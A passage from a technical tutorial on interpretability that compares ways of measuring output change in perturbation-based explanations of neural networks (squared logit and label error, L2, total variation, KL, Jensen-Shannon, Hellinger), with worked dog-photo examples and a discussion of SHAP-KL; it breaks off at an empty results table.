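# Choosing How to Measure Output Change in Perturbation-Based Explanations of Neural Networks

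## What perturbation-based explanations compute

To produce a perturbation-based explanation, an investigator alters part of a neural network's input or internal state, runs the network again, and credits the altered part according to how much the output changed. The best-known version is occlusion, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces to Zeiler and Fergus. In occlusion, the investigator slides a patch across an image, records the change in the prediction at each position, and draws the changes as a heat map.

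A classifier outputs a list of numbers, but drawing a heat map requires a single number for how much the output changed. The output-change measure is the function that computes this number from the original and perturbed outputs.

### One picture, one grey patch

Suppose a classifier that distinguishes dogs, wolves and cats receives a photograph of a dog. Its last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. Here the logits are 4 for dog, 2 for wolf and 0 for cat. Logits have no fixed scale and can be negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all three, which gives 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The predicted label is the class with the highest score on the unaltered photograph, which is dog in this example.

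Suppose that covering the dog's snout with a grey patch changes the logits to 3, 2.5 and 0. The probabilities become 0.604, 0.366 and 0.030. The dog logit falls by 1, the dog probability falls by 0.263, and the gap between the dog and wolf logits shrinks by 1.5. The Euclidean distance between the old and new probabilities is 0.36. The predicted label is still dog, so the snout has no effect if we only compare labels.

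The choice of measure matters because different measures can rank regions differently. If a patch over the grass lowers all three logits by 1.5, every probability stays the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The grass then matters more than the snout when measured by the dog logit (1.5 versus 1), but has no effect when measured by probability.

Published papers measure output change in different ways. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) divides the class logit among the pixels, while *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes occlusion as a map of the drop in the target class's probability. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) defines an explanation as a minimal set of pixels sufficient for the network to predict the same class, so it considers only whether the label stays the same.

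### Three choices in a removal-based explanation

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) reviewed 26 explanation methods that work by removing features. A feature is any unit of input, such as a pixel, a word or a table column. They found that three choices specify a method: how it removes features, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises each feature's influence. The choices are independent, so any combination is a possible method.

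Most networks cannot accept an input with missing features, so removing a feature means replacing it with something else, such as zeros, a default grey, a blurred copy, a sample from a generative model, or an average over values the feature might have taken. The choice matters because, as Covert and colleagues point out, blurring leaves large smooth objects such as mountains in place. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a comparison on remote-sensing images, uses a black patch for occlusion. Whatever the replacement, the result is F(x_S), the model's output when only the features in some subset S are present.

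The choice of behaviour turns F(x_S), which may be a vector, into a single number u(S). The output-change measure is part of this choice. One option is to take the score of the class of interest, perhaps after a simple transformation, and see whether it goes up or down. Another is to compute a loss against the true label. A third is to compute a loss between F(x_S) and the model's output on the full input, which measures the distance from the original prediction. Averaging either loss over a dataset gives a global version of it.

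Occlusion and CXPlain both remove features one at a time by setting them to zero, but occlusion measures output change by the prediction, while CXPlain uses the loss against the true label. If the network misclassifies a picture, a region that supports the wrong label would get a positive score from occlusion but a negative one from CXPlain, because removing the region lowers the loss.

Covert and colleagues cite many papers on how to remove features but only two that explicitly consider which model behaviour to explain. This choice is still easy to overlook. Sarpong and Commey organise the field by five mathematical choices, which do not include the output to explain. In their reporting checklist, however, they first ask researchers to state whether they are attributing a logit, a probability, a loss or something else, and then whether the scores are signed or absolute.

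### Signed change and distance

A signed change has a direction: the dog probability went down by 0.263, or up by it. A distance is never negative, and gives only how far apart two outputs are. (The word is loose for KL divergence, a common way to compare probability distributions. It satisfies no triangle inequality, as *Learning to Infer* (2026) notes.)

Suppose a cat's tail is visible at the edge of the dog photograph, and covering it raises the dog probability. The tail's signed score is negative, which means the tail counted against "dog". A distance gives the tail a positive score, just as it does the snout. However, a signed change in one class misses changes in the other classes. If covering a patch moves probability from wolf to cat and leaves dog unchanged, the signed score is zero, but a distance over the whole vector is not.

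*DECAF* (You, 2026) tries to measure how much information the sign of an output change carries. The method takes an input and an altered copy, reveals both step by step from the same uninformative start, and records the signed difference between the network's two scores at each step. A difference with the same sign as the final one counts as evidence, and one with the opposite sign counts as contradiction. If the final difference is negligible, the differences at every step count as fragility. The three quantities add up exactly to the ordinary absolute response.

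One of You's tests used image tasks in which the effect of an object's colour persisted, disappeared or reversed when the wall behind it changed. Across 30 models, contradiction correlated at 0.961 with how often the labels swapped, while absolute magnitude correlated at −0.036. A second test used 72 models and natural photographs with exchanged backgrounds, and compared cases with nearly identical magnitudes. The largest of the three components agreed with independently measured behaviour 96.4% of the time, against 35.0% for magnitude alone. The 35.0% is about what guessing among three roles would give, a nearly inevitable result because the cases were matched on magnitude. The second test is therefore good evidence that direction carries information that magnitude does not, but weak evidence about how often absolute values mislead people in ordinary use.

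### Four procedures that need a measure

The simplest procedure removes one feature and measures how much the output changes. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) writes the score of feature i as u(D) − u(D without i), where D is the full set of features. Signed changes and distances both work here, though occlusion normally uses a signed drop. The procedure needs no gradients, so even a discontinuous measure like "did the label flip?" is usable. It also takes little compute, because it needs only one perturbed input per feature or patch; occlusion took 49 forward passes per image in You's comparison. Its weakness is that it tests each feature only with all the others present. If a model multiplies two features, both equal to 1, and removed features are replaced with 0, removing either one drops the output from 1 to 0. Each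 feature therefore scores 1, although removing both would also lower the output by only 1. If the model instead outputs the larger of the two, removing either one changes nothing, so both score 0.

Shapley values deal with this by averaging over subsets. The method, which comes from cooperative game theory, adds the features one at a time in a random order and records how much u changes when feature i arrives. Feature i's Shapley value is the average change over all orders. Equivalently, it is a weighted average of u(S with i) − u(S) over every subset S that lacks i, with weight |S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d! for d features. In the multiplication example, whichever feature arrives second gets the full 1, so each ends up with 1/2. The scores always sum to the difference in u between the full input and the empty one, which requires signed differences so that negative contributions can cancel positive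 ones. The function u can still be based on distance to the full output, and each contribution is then a signed gain or loss in closeness. The calculation needs no gradients, but an exact one covers 2^d subsets. Sarpong and Commey call this generally infeasible beyond 20 features, so in practice people sample.

Mask optimisation searches for one good perturbation instead of scoring features separately. A mask is a vector of weights from 0 to 1 that set how much of each input component to keep, with filler replacing the rest. Fong and Vedaldi's "meaningful perturbations" method searches for a small deletion that lowers the class score as much as possible. This requires a signed score, since an unsigned one would not distinguish a large fall from a large rise. Other methods search for a small region that preserves the prediction by itself, and these can use the class score or a distance from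 the original output. Continuous masks over thousands of pixels are usually found by gradient descent, which requires backpropagating from the measure through the network to the mask. Sarpong and Commey's statement that perturbation methods require no backpropagation therefore applies to occlusion and to methods that average over random masks, but not to masks optimised this way. Gradient descent also cannot use a yes-or-no measure such as whether the predicted label stayed the same, because the gradient of such a measure is zero almost everywhere.

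Activation patching perturbs a network's internal activations. For example, we run a language model on "The capital of France is" and store its activations. We then run it on "The capital of Italy is", but overwrite the activation at one chosen place, such as one layer's output at one word, with the stored one. If the model's output shifts from Rome towards Paris, that place carried information about which country the sentence was about. The logit difference, Paris minus Rome, suits this question because it is signed and rises if the patch moved the answer in the expected direction. KL divergence between the next-token distributions with and without the patch also works, and it captures anything else the patch disturbed, but it doesn't show the direction of the change. Patching needs no gradients, just one forward pass per place after the initial runs.

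An experiment on GPT-2, a small language model, suggests how the choice of measure affects the results. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) gradually moved activations at layer 1 towards other activations, a method closely related to patching. It measured the effect both as KL divergence between next-token distributions and as Euclidean distance between activations at layer 11. The overall results were similar, but under KL divergence the sudden jumps were more concentrated and came only after more than 40% of the original activation had been replaced. KL divergence also rose like a step when the paper perturbed the final layer linearly, right before the model converts activations into logits. Very little computation is left at that point, so much of the step presumably comes from the softmax and the measure rather than from earlier layers.

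### Distances that measure something else

Explanation papers contain many L2 norms and squared errors that don't measure output change. Many of these measure how far the perturbed input is from the original. LIME, for example, fits a linear model to the network's behaviour on many perturbed copies of an input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a formula for LIME in which each copy is weighted by a function of the original input and the copy. The formula also contains a squared error on outputs, but this compares the linear model with the network on the same copy, so it measures how well the linear model fits.

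Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *c-Eval*, use an input distance to grade explanations. They hold the explanation's pixels fixed and find the smallest change to the rest of the image, in L2 norm, that flips the label. If that change is large, the fixed pixels were probably important. For one photograph of a Bernese mountain dog, a LIME explanation scored 0.6297 and an arbitrary central square of the same size scored 0.6154. These scores measure change in the pixels, and the output is used only to check whether the label has flipped. Vu and colleagues call this quantity distortion, but in rate-distortion explanations, a family of mask methods, distortion means the change in the output. Counterfactual explanations, which name a change to the input that would change the answer, also use input distances. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tries a scaled L1 distance and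 one based on cosine similarity.

People also measure the distance between two explanations. Max-sensitivity, a standard stability test, is the largest value of ‖φ(f, y) − φ(f, x)‖ over all inputs y within an input distance r of x, where φ(f, x) is the list of scores that explains network f on input x. The formula contains no change in output, although computing φ may well have involved one.

That hidden dependence can matter when two explanations disagree. Sarpong and Commey report a study by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both methods explain the same scalar output at the same feature granularity before treating such a disagreement as substantive.

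## The common measures: range, gradient and a worked comparison

Papers on explaining classifiers usually use one of a few output-change measures. Some of these compare a single number for the predicted label, and the rest compare the whole set of probabilities. In the formulas below, p and q are the network's softmax probabilities on the original and perturbed inputs, and c is the predicted label. The subscript k indexes the classes, so p_k is the original probability of class k.

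### Measures of a single class

Squared logit error is the squared change in the predicted label's logit. Squared label error is the squared change in its softmax probability, (p_c − q_c)². *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) defines both as options for rate-distortion explanations and points out that only squared label error is unaffected by adding a constant to every logit. The patch over the grass, which lowered all three logits by 1.5, therefore scores 2.25 by squared logit error and zero by squared label error. The usual classification loss depends only on the probabilities, so training doesn't constrain the overall level of the logits, and a score that depends on it is hard to interpret.

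Squared logit error has no upper limit. Squared label error cannot exceed 1, and for a particular input the limit is usually lower, because a probability cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1. If the dog probability starts at 0.867, a fall can produce a squared label error of up to 0.751, but a rise can produce at most 0.018. A perturbation that makes the network more confident therefore gets a small squared label error, however much it changes the logits.

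### Measures of the whole distribution

L2 distance is the square root of the sum of (p_k − q_k)² over all classes. It reaches its maximum, √2, when all the probability moves from one class to another, so the maximum of squared L2 is 2. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) names L2 distance and KL divergence as alternatives to squared label error within the same explanation method.

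Total variation is half the sum of |p_k − q_k|, which is the amount of probability that has moved. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) defines it equivalently as the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to the same set of classes. It ranges from 0 to 1, though some authors leave out the half, which makes the range 0 to 2.

L2 distance and total variation behave very differently when there are many classes, even though they can look interchangeable in a three-class example. Suppose a language model moves half of its probability from one token (a word or word fragment) to another. Total variation is 0.5 and L2 distance is 0.707. If the same half moves from 1,000 tokens to 1,000 others, spread evenly across each group, total variation is still 0.5, but L2 distance is only 0.022 because squaring gives small differences very little weight.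 An L2 distance of 0.02 could therefore mean that the output barely changed or that half of the probability moved.

KL divergence, KL(p‖q), is the sum of p_k ln(p_k/q_k). It is zero only when p and q are the same. Gibbs and Su give its range as 0 to infinity, and it is infinite if q assigns zero probability to a class that has nonzero probability under p. Softmax never produces an exact zero from finite logits, so in principle KL divergence between two softmax outputs is always finite, but it has no upper bound.

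The order of the arguments matters. KL(p‖q) weights each class by its original probability, so, as *Tracking large chemical reaction networks and rare events by neural networks* (2025) notes, it penalises a q that underestimates p. KL(q‖p) weights by the perturbed probability instead. Suppose a perturbation raises a token's probability from one in a million to 0.3, while every other token shrinks in proportion. KL(p‖q) is 0.36, almost entirely because the other tokens lost 30% of their probability. KL(q‖p) is 3.5, because the first token became 300,000 times more likely. The two directions give similar values when the change is small, so a paper's failure to state which one it uses matters mainly for large perturbations.

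Jensen-Shannon divergence removes the asymmetry. It takes the average of the two distributions, m = (p + q)/2, and averages KL(p‖m) and KL(q‖m). Neither term can become infinite, because m is at least half of p and half of q everywhere. The divergence is at most log 2, which is 0.693 with natural logarithms, and its square root is a metric, so the square root satisfies the triangle inequality (Nielsen, 2025, *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence*).

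The squared Hellinger distance is half the sum of (√p_k − √q_k)² and ranges from 0 to 1. Definitions vary, so a reported Hellinger value is ambiguous unless its source gives the formula. Gibbs and Su omit the factor of ½, so their unsquared distance has a maximum of √2, and they note that some texts use "Hellinger distance" for the square. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a guide to validating AI in physics, includes the factor.

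*LIPEx* (Zhu, Cangelosi and colleagues, 2023) is a perturbation-based explainer that uses squared Hellinger distance. It fits a simple softmax model to a classifier's outputs on 1,000 perturbed copies of an input, so here the distance compares two models on the same copy, like the squared error in LIME. Zhu and colleagues chose it because it is symmetric, stays below half of KL divergence and keeps within a quadratic factor of total variation. They also tried total variation and report in a footnote that it did worse, without giving figures. LIPEx slightly outperformed LIME in most feature-removal tests, but LIME also fits a different kind of model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the distance itself.

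KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence, total variation and squared Hellinger distance are all f-divergences, which sum a convex function of the ratio q_k/p_k, weighted by p_k. Nielsen notes that f-divergences are monotone under coarse-graining, which means that merging classes can never increase them. Merging can increase L2 distance, however. If the dog probability falls by 0.161 while wolf and cat gain 0.142 and 0.019, L2 distance is 0.216, but merging wolf and cat into "not dog" raises it to 0.228.

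| Measure | Range | Symmetric | Ignores a constant added to all logits | What else it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared logit error | 0 to ∞ | Yes, for a fixed class | No | Every other logit |
| Squared label error | 0 to 1 | Yes, for a fixed class | Yes | Movement of probability among the other classes |
| L2 distance | 0 to √2 | Yes | Yes | Most of a change spread thinly over many classes |
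| Total variation | 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes | How the moved probability is divided among classes |
| KL(p‖q) | 0 to ∞ | No | Yes | Which of the originally improbable classes gained |
| KL(q‖p) | 0 to ∞ | No | Yes | How far a class has fallen once it is near zero |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0 to 0.693 | Yes | Yes | Further movement once p and q barely overlap |
| Squared Hellinger | 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes | Further movement once p and q barely overlap |

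### Two perturbations in opposite orders

The dog photograph has logits (4, 2, 0) and probabilities (0.867, 0.117, 0.016) for dog, wolf and cat. Perturbation A lowers the dog logit by 1, giving (3, 2, 0) and probabilities (0.705, 0.260, 0.035). Perturbation B leaves the dog logit unchanged and swaps the other two, giving (4, 0, 2) and probabilities (0.867, 0.016, 0.117). Perturbations C and D lower the dog logit by 10 and 20, giving (−6, 2, 0) and (−16, 2, 0).

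| Measure | A: (3, 2, 0) | B: (4, 0, 2) | C: (−6, 2, 0) | D: (−16, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared logit error | 1 | 0 | 100 | 400 |
| Squared label error | 0.026 | 0 | 0.751 | 0.751 |
| L2 distance | 0.216 | 0.143 | 1.159 | 1.160 |
| Total variation | 0.161 | 0.101 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| KL(p‖q) | 0.073 | 0.203 | 6.65 | 15.32 |
| KL(q‖p) | 0.089 | 0.203 | 2.01 | 2.02 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.020 | 0.044 | 0.487 | 0.488 |
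| Squared Hellinger | 0.020 | 0.047 | 0.619 | 0.635 |

The first four measures rank A above B, and the last four rank B above A. Unlike the two single-class measures, L2 distance and total variation register B, but they still rank A higher because they depend on differences in probability, and A moves 0.161 of probability while B moves 0.101.

KL divergence depends on ratios. In B, the wolf probability falls by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which contributes 0.117 × 2 = 0.235 to KL(p‖q). The cat probability rises by the same factor and contributes −0.016 × 2 = −0.032, so the total is 0.203. In A, the dog probability falls by a factor of 1.23, which contributes 0.179. The gains for wolf and cat contribute −0.106, so the total is 0.073. Jensen-Shannon divergence and squared Hellinger distance are bounded, but they also give extra weight to large proportional changes in small probabilities,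 so they too score B higher than A.

The worked comparison doesn't show that the measures usually disagree. *Tracking large chemical reaction networks and rare events by neural networks* scored models of a genetic switch by total variation, KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance, and found a consistent tendency across three training runs. That study compared approximate distributions with a reference rather than comparing features, so it doesn't show how often feature rankings change. The measures disagree about A and B because one affects the predicted label and the other affects only the less likely classes. We should expect the most disagreement when the perturbations being compared differ in this way.

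### What a value in one measure implies about another

A small KL divergence guarantees that the other probability-based measures are small too. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) uses the standard inequality that total variation is at most √(KL/2). The predicted label's probability can change by no more than the total variation, and L2 distance is at most √2 times the total variation. A KL divergence of 0.02 therefore limits the change in the predicted label's probability to 0.1 and the L2 distance to about 0.14. The same paper bounds squared Hellinger distance by 1 − exp(−KL/2), which is about 0.01 here.

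A small total variation, however, does not guarantee a small KL divergence. If a class falls from a probability of 0.01 to one in a billion and the other classes grow in proportion, total variation is only 0.01 but KL(p‖q) is about 0.15. Lowering that probability further would raise KL(p‖q) without limit while total variation stayed at 0.01. So a small L2 distance or squared label error does not show that KL divergence is small.

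The choice between Jensen-Shannon divergence and squared Hellinger distance rarely matters much. *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) proves bounds that, with the definitions above, put Jensen-Shannon divergence between 0.693 and 1 times squared Hellinger distance. For A and B the ratios are 0.99 and 0.93.

### Saturation

Going from C to D lowers the dog logit by another 10. The dog probability was already 0.0003 at C, so it has almost no room to fall. Squared label error stays at 0.751, the highest value it can reach when the dog probability falls, and L2 distance and total variation also barely change. KL(p‖q) rises from 6.65 to 15.32, an increase of 8.67, which is 10 times the dog probability on the original input. It keeps rising because it contains −ln q_c, which grows by 1 each time the logit falls by 1 when q_c is tiny.

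The reverse direction, KL(q‖p), barely changes because it weights the dog term by the perturbed probability, which is almost zero. KL(q‖p) has no upper bound over all possible p and q, but for fixed original probabilities it cannot exceed the logarithm of 1 over the smallest of them, which is 4.14 in this example. KL divergence therefore avoids saturation only in the forward direction, KL(p‖q).

It is also true at only one end of the probability scale. Suppose the network starts with logits (12, 2, 0) and a perturbation lowers the dog logit from 12 to 10. The dog probability falls from 0.99995 to 0.99962. Squared logit error is 4, but squared label error is about 0.0000001 and KL(p‖q) is 0.0002. KL(p‖q) responds strongly when a perturbation destroys a confident prediction, but hardly at all when the prediction only becomes somewhat less confident.

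Because KL divergence has no upper limit, a few inputs can dominate its average. In a set of ten photographs, nine with the change in A and one with the change in D, the mean KL(p‖q) is 1.6, and the D photograph accounts for 96% of it. The mean squared label error is 0.099, and the D photograph accounts for 76% of it. If that photograph had the change in C instead, mean KL(p‖q) would fall by more than half, while mean squared label error would stay the same. It is debatable whether C and D should count as different, since the network assigns almost no probability to "dog" in either case. The median or the individual values would show whether a few inputs dominate the mean.

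### Gradients in the perturbed logits

Mask optimisation starts from the measure's gradient in the perturbed logits, which is easiest to calculate for KL(p‖q). Cavalcanti and Wilson (2026), in *SoftWater*, a paper on compressing the last layer of language models, write it in terms of the original logits z and the change d in each logit:

KL(p‖q) = ln Σ exp(z_k + d_k) − ln Σ exp(z_k) − Σ p_k d_k

For perturbation A, this is 3.349 − 4.143 + 0.867 = 0.073, as before. We differentiate with respect to the perturbed logit of class k to get the gradient. The first term gives exp(z_k + d_k) divided by the sum of all such exponentials, which is q_k. The second term is constant, and the third gives −p_k, so the gradient is q_k − p_k.

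Each entry of this gradient lies between −1 and 1, so KL(p‖q) never becomes steep, although it has no maximum. The gradient of squared logit error with respect to the predicted label's logit is twice the change in that logit, so it can grow without limit.

For squared label error, we first need the derivative of the softmax. Raising the predicted label's own logit raises q_c at a rate of q_c(1 − q_c), and raising the logit of another class k lowers q_c at a rate of q_c q_k. The chain rule then gives a gradient in the predicted label's logit of

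2(q_c − p_c) q_c(1 − q_c)

The factor q_c(1 − q_c) is at most 1/4 and goes to zero as q_c approaches 0 or 1. Squared label error is therefore near its ceiling in C and D, but its slope with respect to the dog logit is almost zero, at −0.0005 for C and −0.00000002 for D. The slope of KL(p‖q) is −0.867 in both. Gradient descent from D would raise the dog logit immediately under KL(p‖q) but would hardly move it under squared label error. This is one way the choice of measure could affect the size of the final mask.

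Squared label error is flat under perturbation B for a different reason. The dog probability equals its original value, so the factor q_c − p_c is zero, and so is the gradient with respect to every logit. The gradient of KL(p‖q) is 0 for dog, −0.101 for wolf and 0.101 for cat, so gradient descent would undo the swap.

Of the probability-based measures, only KL(p‖q) keeps a substantial slope in the logit of an originally likely class whose probability has collapsed. The others lose their gradient at different rates. For squared L2, the gradient entry for class k has a factor of q_k, and the slope in the dog logit is −0.0009 for C. For KL(q‖p), the entry is q_k times (ln(q_k/p_k) − KL(q‖p)), which also goes to zero with q_k because q_k shrinks faster than the logarithm grows. Squared Hellinger distance loses its gradient more slowly, in proportion to √q_k. Its slope in the dog logit is −0.008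 for C, about 16 times that of squared label error, but only −0.00005 for D.

### Slopes at zero change

KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise, so the unperturbed output is a minimum. Because the divergence is smooth, its gradient there is zero. The formula gives the same answer, since q_k − p_k is zero when q = p. Squared logit error, squared label error, squared L2, Jensen-Shannon divergence and squared Hellinger distance also have zero gradient there. This is a problem for fast circuit-search methods that estimate a component's effect from a gradient at the unperturbed run.

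Unsquared L2 distance has a kink at zero instead. If we change the dog logit by a small amount t, L2 distance is about 0.154|t|, so its slope is −0.154 when t is negative, 0.154 when t is positive, and undefined at t = 0. KL(p‖q) is about 0.058t² for the same change. Doubling t from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles L2 distance, from 0.0015 to 0.0031, and quadruples KL(p‖q), from 0.000006 to 0.000023.

The kink means that the slope of L2 distance doesn't shrink as the output approaches the original, so gradient descent with a fixed step can overshoot zero repeatedly. Squaring the distance is the easiest remedy. Total variation, unsquared Hellinger distance and the square root of Jensen-Shannon divergence have the same kink. Total variation also has kinks wherever a class's probability crosses its original value.

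A measure that shrinks with the square of the change also quickly becomes very small. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* that if two distributions differ by a relative amount δ, their KL divergence is typically of order δ², which makes the computed value vulnerable to rounding errors.

### Which small changes each measure registers

For small changes, we can also compare the measures class by class. Let F be the matrix diag(p) − pp^T, which has p_k(1 − p_k) on the diagonal and −p_j p_k elsewhere. If d is a small change in the logits, the probabilities change by approximately Fd. Entry k of Fd is p_k(d_k − d̄), where d̄ is the average logit change, weighted by the original probabilities. A class therefore gains probability only if its logit change is greater than this average.

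Cavalcanti and Wilson expand KL(p‖q) around zero change. The value and the gradient are both zero there, so the first term that survives is the quadratic one, and its matrix of second derivatives is F. Squared L2 and squared label error follow directly from the approximate change in probability:

- KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ d^T F d = ½ Σ p_k (d_k − d̄)²
- squared L2 ≈ d^T F² d = Σ p_k² (d_k − d̄)²
- squared label error ≈ the square of entry c of Fd = p_c² (d_c − d̄)²

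KL divergence is thus half the variance of the logit change. It weights classes by their probability, whereas squared L2 weights them by its square. For a class with probability 0.5, a logit change that differs from the average by 1 contributes 0.25 to both. For a class with probability 0.01, it contributes 0.005 to KL divergence but only 0.0001 to squared L2, a fiftyfold difference. If the interesting effects of a perturbation are likely to be among rare classes or tokens, squared L2 will mostly miss them.

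The expansion also shows which small changes produce no response. None of the three measures responds to a change that is equal for every logit, because each d_k then equals d̄. For KL divergence and squared L2, that is the only such change. Squared label error also does not respond to any change in which the predicted label's logit moves by exactly the average. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the predicted label's probability depends, to first order, on only one linear combination of the 50,000 logit changes.

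KL(q‖p) has the same expansion as KL(p‖q). Jensen-Shannon divergence and squared Hellinger distance are both about ⅛ d^T F d, a quarter of KL divergence. *Topological Data Analysis in Information Space* (2019) gives the equivalent geometric result, that Jensen-Shannon divergence defines lengths half those from KL divergence. For sufficiently small perturbations, these four measures therefore rank features identically, apart from near-ties, so the choice among them makes no practical difference, although the choice between any of them and L2 distance still does.

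Cavalcanti and Wilson's experiments indicate how much the weighting can matter. They rounded the weights in the last layer of five language models to save memory, and used the averaged diagonal of F to decide how finely to round the weights for each token. At 2 bits per weight, this caused 6.5 to 8.3 times less KL divergence than a method designed to minimise squared error in the logits. We should expect some advantage, because they scored the methods by KL divergence, which theirs approximately minimises. The size of the advantage is probably due to how uneven token probabilities are, since the two weightings would be nearly the same if all tokens were about equally likely.

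All of this holds only for small logit changes. If the dog logit falls by 0.1, the approximation gives a KL divergence of 0.00058 and the true value is 0.00059. For A, where it falls by 1, the approximation gives 0.058 and the true value is 0.073. For B, the approximation gives a KL divergence of 0.246 when the true value is 0.203, and a squared label error of 0.031 when the true value is zero. The last error arises because the dog probability rises and then falls back during the swap. Halfway through, the logits are (4, 1, 1) and the dog probability is 0.909, because wolf has lost more probability than cat has gained. By the end it is back at 0.867. Replacing a region of an image or an activation in a network often moves logits by more than 1, so it is safer to compute the measures in full.

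## Deciding what to compare: one class or the whole distribution

To explain why a network predicted "dog", we need to measure how its score for dog changes. If we want to explain why it gave dog 0.52 and wolf 0.45, we need to compare whole distributions, because we are also explaining the wolf probability. The choice between one class and the whole distribution comes before the choice of a measure such as squared label error or KL divergence, and it can reverse a ranking of features.

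### How a class score can overstate the class

In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) argue that scores for one class can mislead people about how likely that class is. They call a method class-dependent if its scores change with the class being explained, as they do for LIME, SHAP (which estimates Shapley values) and Grad-CAM (which uses gradients at an inner layer of an image network). These methods give low scores to features that count against the selected class, so a reader who sees only the top-scoring features misses the evidence against it. In their example, a full hospital note containing "denies chest pain" might imply a 55% chance that the patient will be readmitted, but the chance might appear to be 80% to a reader who doesn't see "denies".

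Label leakage occurs when the selected class is the true label and the top-scoring features predict that label better, on average, than the whole input. This is possible because the method used the label to choose the features. In one of the paper's proofs, x₁ is a random number between 0 and 1, x₂ is always 0.5, and the probability of label 1 is the average of the two. The explanation keeps x₁ when it supports the true label and keeps the uninformative x₂ when it doesn't. If x₁ is 0.2 and the true label is 1, the full input gives that label a probability of 0.35, but hiding x₁ raises it to 0.5. If the true label is 0 instead, the explanation keeps x₁ and that label's probability is 0.65, the same as with the full input. The average log-probability of the true label is −0.650 with the full input and −0.550 with the one chosen feature.

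Using the predicted label instead of the true one prevents leakage on average. The explanation then depends only on the input, and nothing computed from the input can contain more information about the label than the input itself. But Jethani and colleagues prove that, for particular inputs, the explanation can still make the predicted class look too likely.

Their example has three classes and two yes-or-no features. Feature x₁ is 1 in 80% of inputs, and x₂ is independently 1 in half of them. The model gives class 1 a probability of 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Otherwise it gives class 1 a probability of 0.5 and each of the other two classes 0.25, so it always predicts class 1. Suppose both features are 0 and the explanation shows only x₂. Among all inputs with x₂ = 0, class 1 has an average probability of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The reader would therefore conclude that class 1 is 90% likely,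 although the model gives it 50% for this input.

### SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL

Jethani and colleagues propose what they call distribution-aware methods, which depend only on the input and favour features that keep the predicted distribution close to the original. SHAP-KL does this by computing Shapley values for

u(S) = −KL(p ‖ p_S)

where p is the distribution given the full input and p_S is the distribution given only the features in S. A feature's contribution is positive if adding it brings p_S closer to p. This is the same as the average increase in the log-probability of the label, weighting each possible label by its original probability. FastSHAP-KL uses the same u(S), but trains a network to output the scores in one pass.

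Both methods obtain p_S from a surrogate, a second network that learns to match the correct distribution when random parts of the input are missing. SHAP-S uses the same surrogate but computes Shapley values for the probability of one class, so comparing it with SHAP-KL isolates the effect of u(S).

In the example, when both features are 0, the probability of class 1 is 0.7 with neither feature known, 0.5 with only x₁ known, 0.9 with only x₂ known and 0.5 with both known. SHAP-S therefore gives x₁ a score of −0.3 and x₂ a score of +0.1. For SHAP-KL, the corresponding values of u(S) are −0.087, 0, −0.511 and 0, so x₁ scores +0.30 and x₂ scores −0.21, which reverses both signs. The table gives the probability of class 1 that a reader would infer from the top-scoring feature alone.

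| x₁, x₂ | Share of inputs | Full input | Top feature by SHAP-S | Top feature by SHAP-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 40% | 0.5 | 0.75 (x₁) | 0.5 (x₂) |
| 1, 0 | 40% | 1.0 | 0.9 (x₂) | 0.9 (x₂) |
| 0, 1 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 (tie) | 0.5 (tie) |
| 0, 0 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.9 (x₂) | 0.5 (x₁) |

SHAP-S overstates class 1 for half of all inputs, while SHAP-KL never does. Two other methods also avoid the overstatement here. The first sets u(S) to minus the squared label error, and ranking by its Shapley values gives the same top features as SHAP-KL in every row. The second ranks the SHAP-S scores by absolute value, so x₁'s −0.3 outranks x₂'s +0.1. With only two classes, the SHAP-S scores for one class are the negatives of those for the other, so this second ranking gives the same top features whichever label is true, which rules out label leakage on average. The overstatement in this example therefore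 comes from ranking features by a signed score and showing only the top ones, and any measure of distance from the original prediction would help.

### Ten methods on three clinical datasets

Jethani and colleagues compared seven class-dependent methods with three distribution-aware ones: SHAP-KL, FastSHAP-KL and REAL-X, an earlier method that trains a network to select a small set of features. The datasets were electrocardiograms with or without right bundle branch block (a conduction fault), retinal photographs with five grades of diabetic eye disease, and discharge summaries of patients who did or did not return to hospital within 30 days.

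To evaluate a method, they kept only the top n% of each input's features, recorded the log-probability a surrogate assigned to the true label, and averaged over the test set. They repeated this for 13 values of n from 0 to 100. The area under the resulting curve, which they call iAUC, is an average log-probability, so values closer to zero are better.

When the class-dependent methods used the true label, many of them scored higher with a subset of features than with the full input, on all three datasets. Either label leakage or an imperfect surrogate could cause this. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL cannot leak the label on average, so any excess over their full-input scores must come from errors in the surrogate. FastSHAP-KL slightly exceeded the full-input score on the retinal photographs, as did SHAP-KL on the discharge summaries, but by less than the class-dependent methods. This is fairly good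 evidence that leakage caused most of the class-dependent methods' excess.

The results were more mixed when the class-dependent methods used the predicted label, as they usually would in practice:

| Method | Heart traces | Retinal photographs | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
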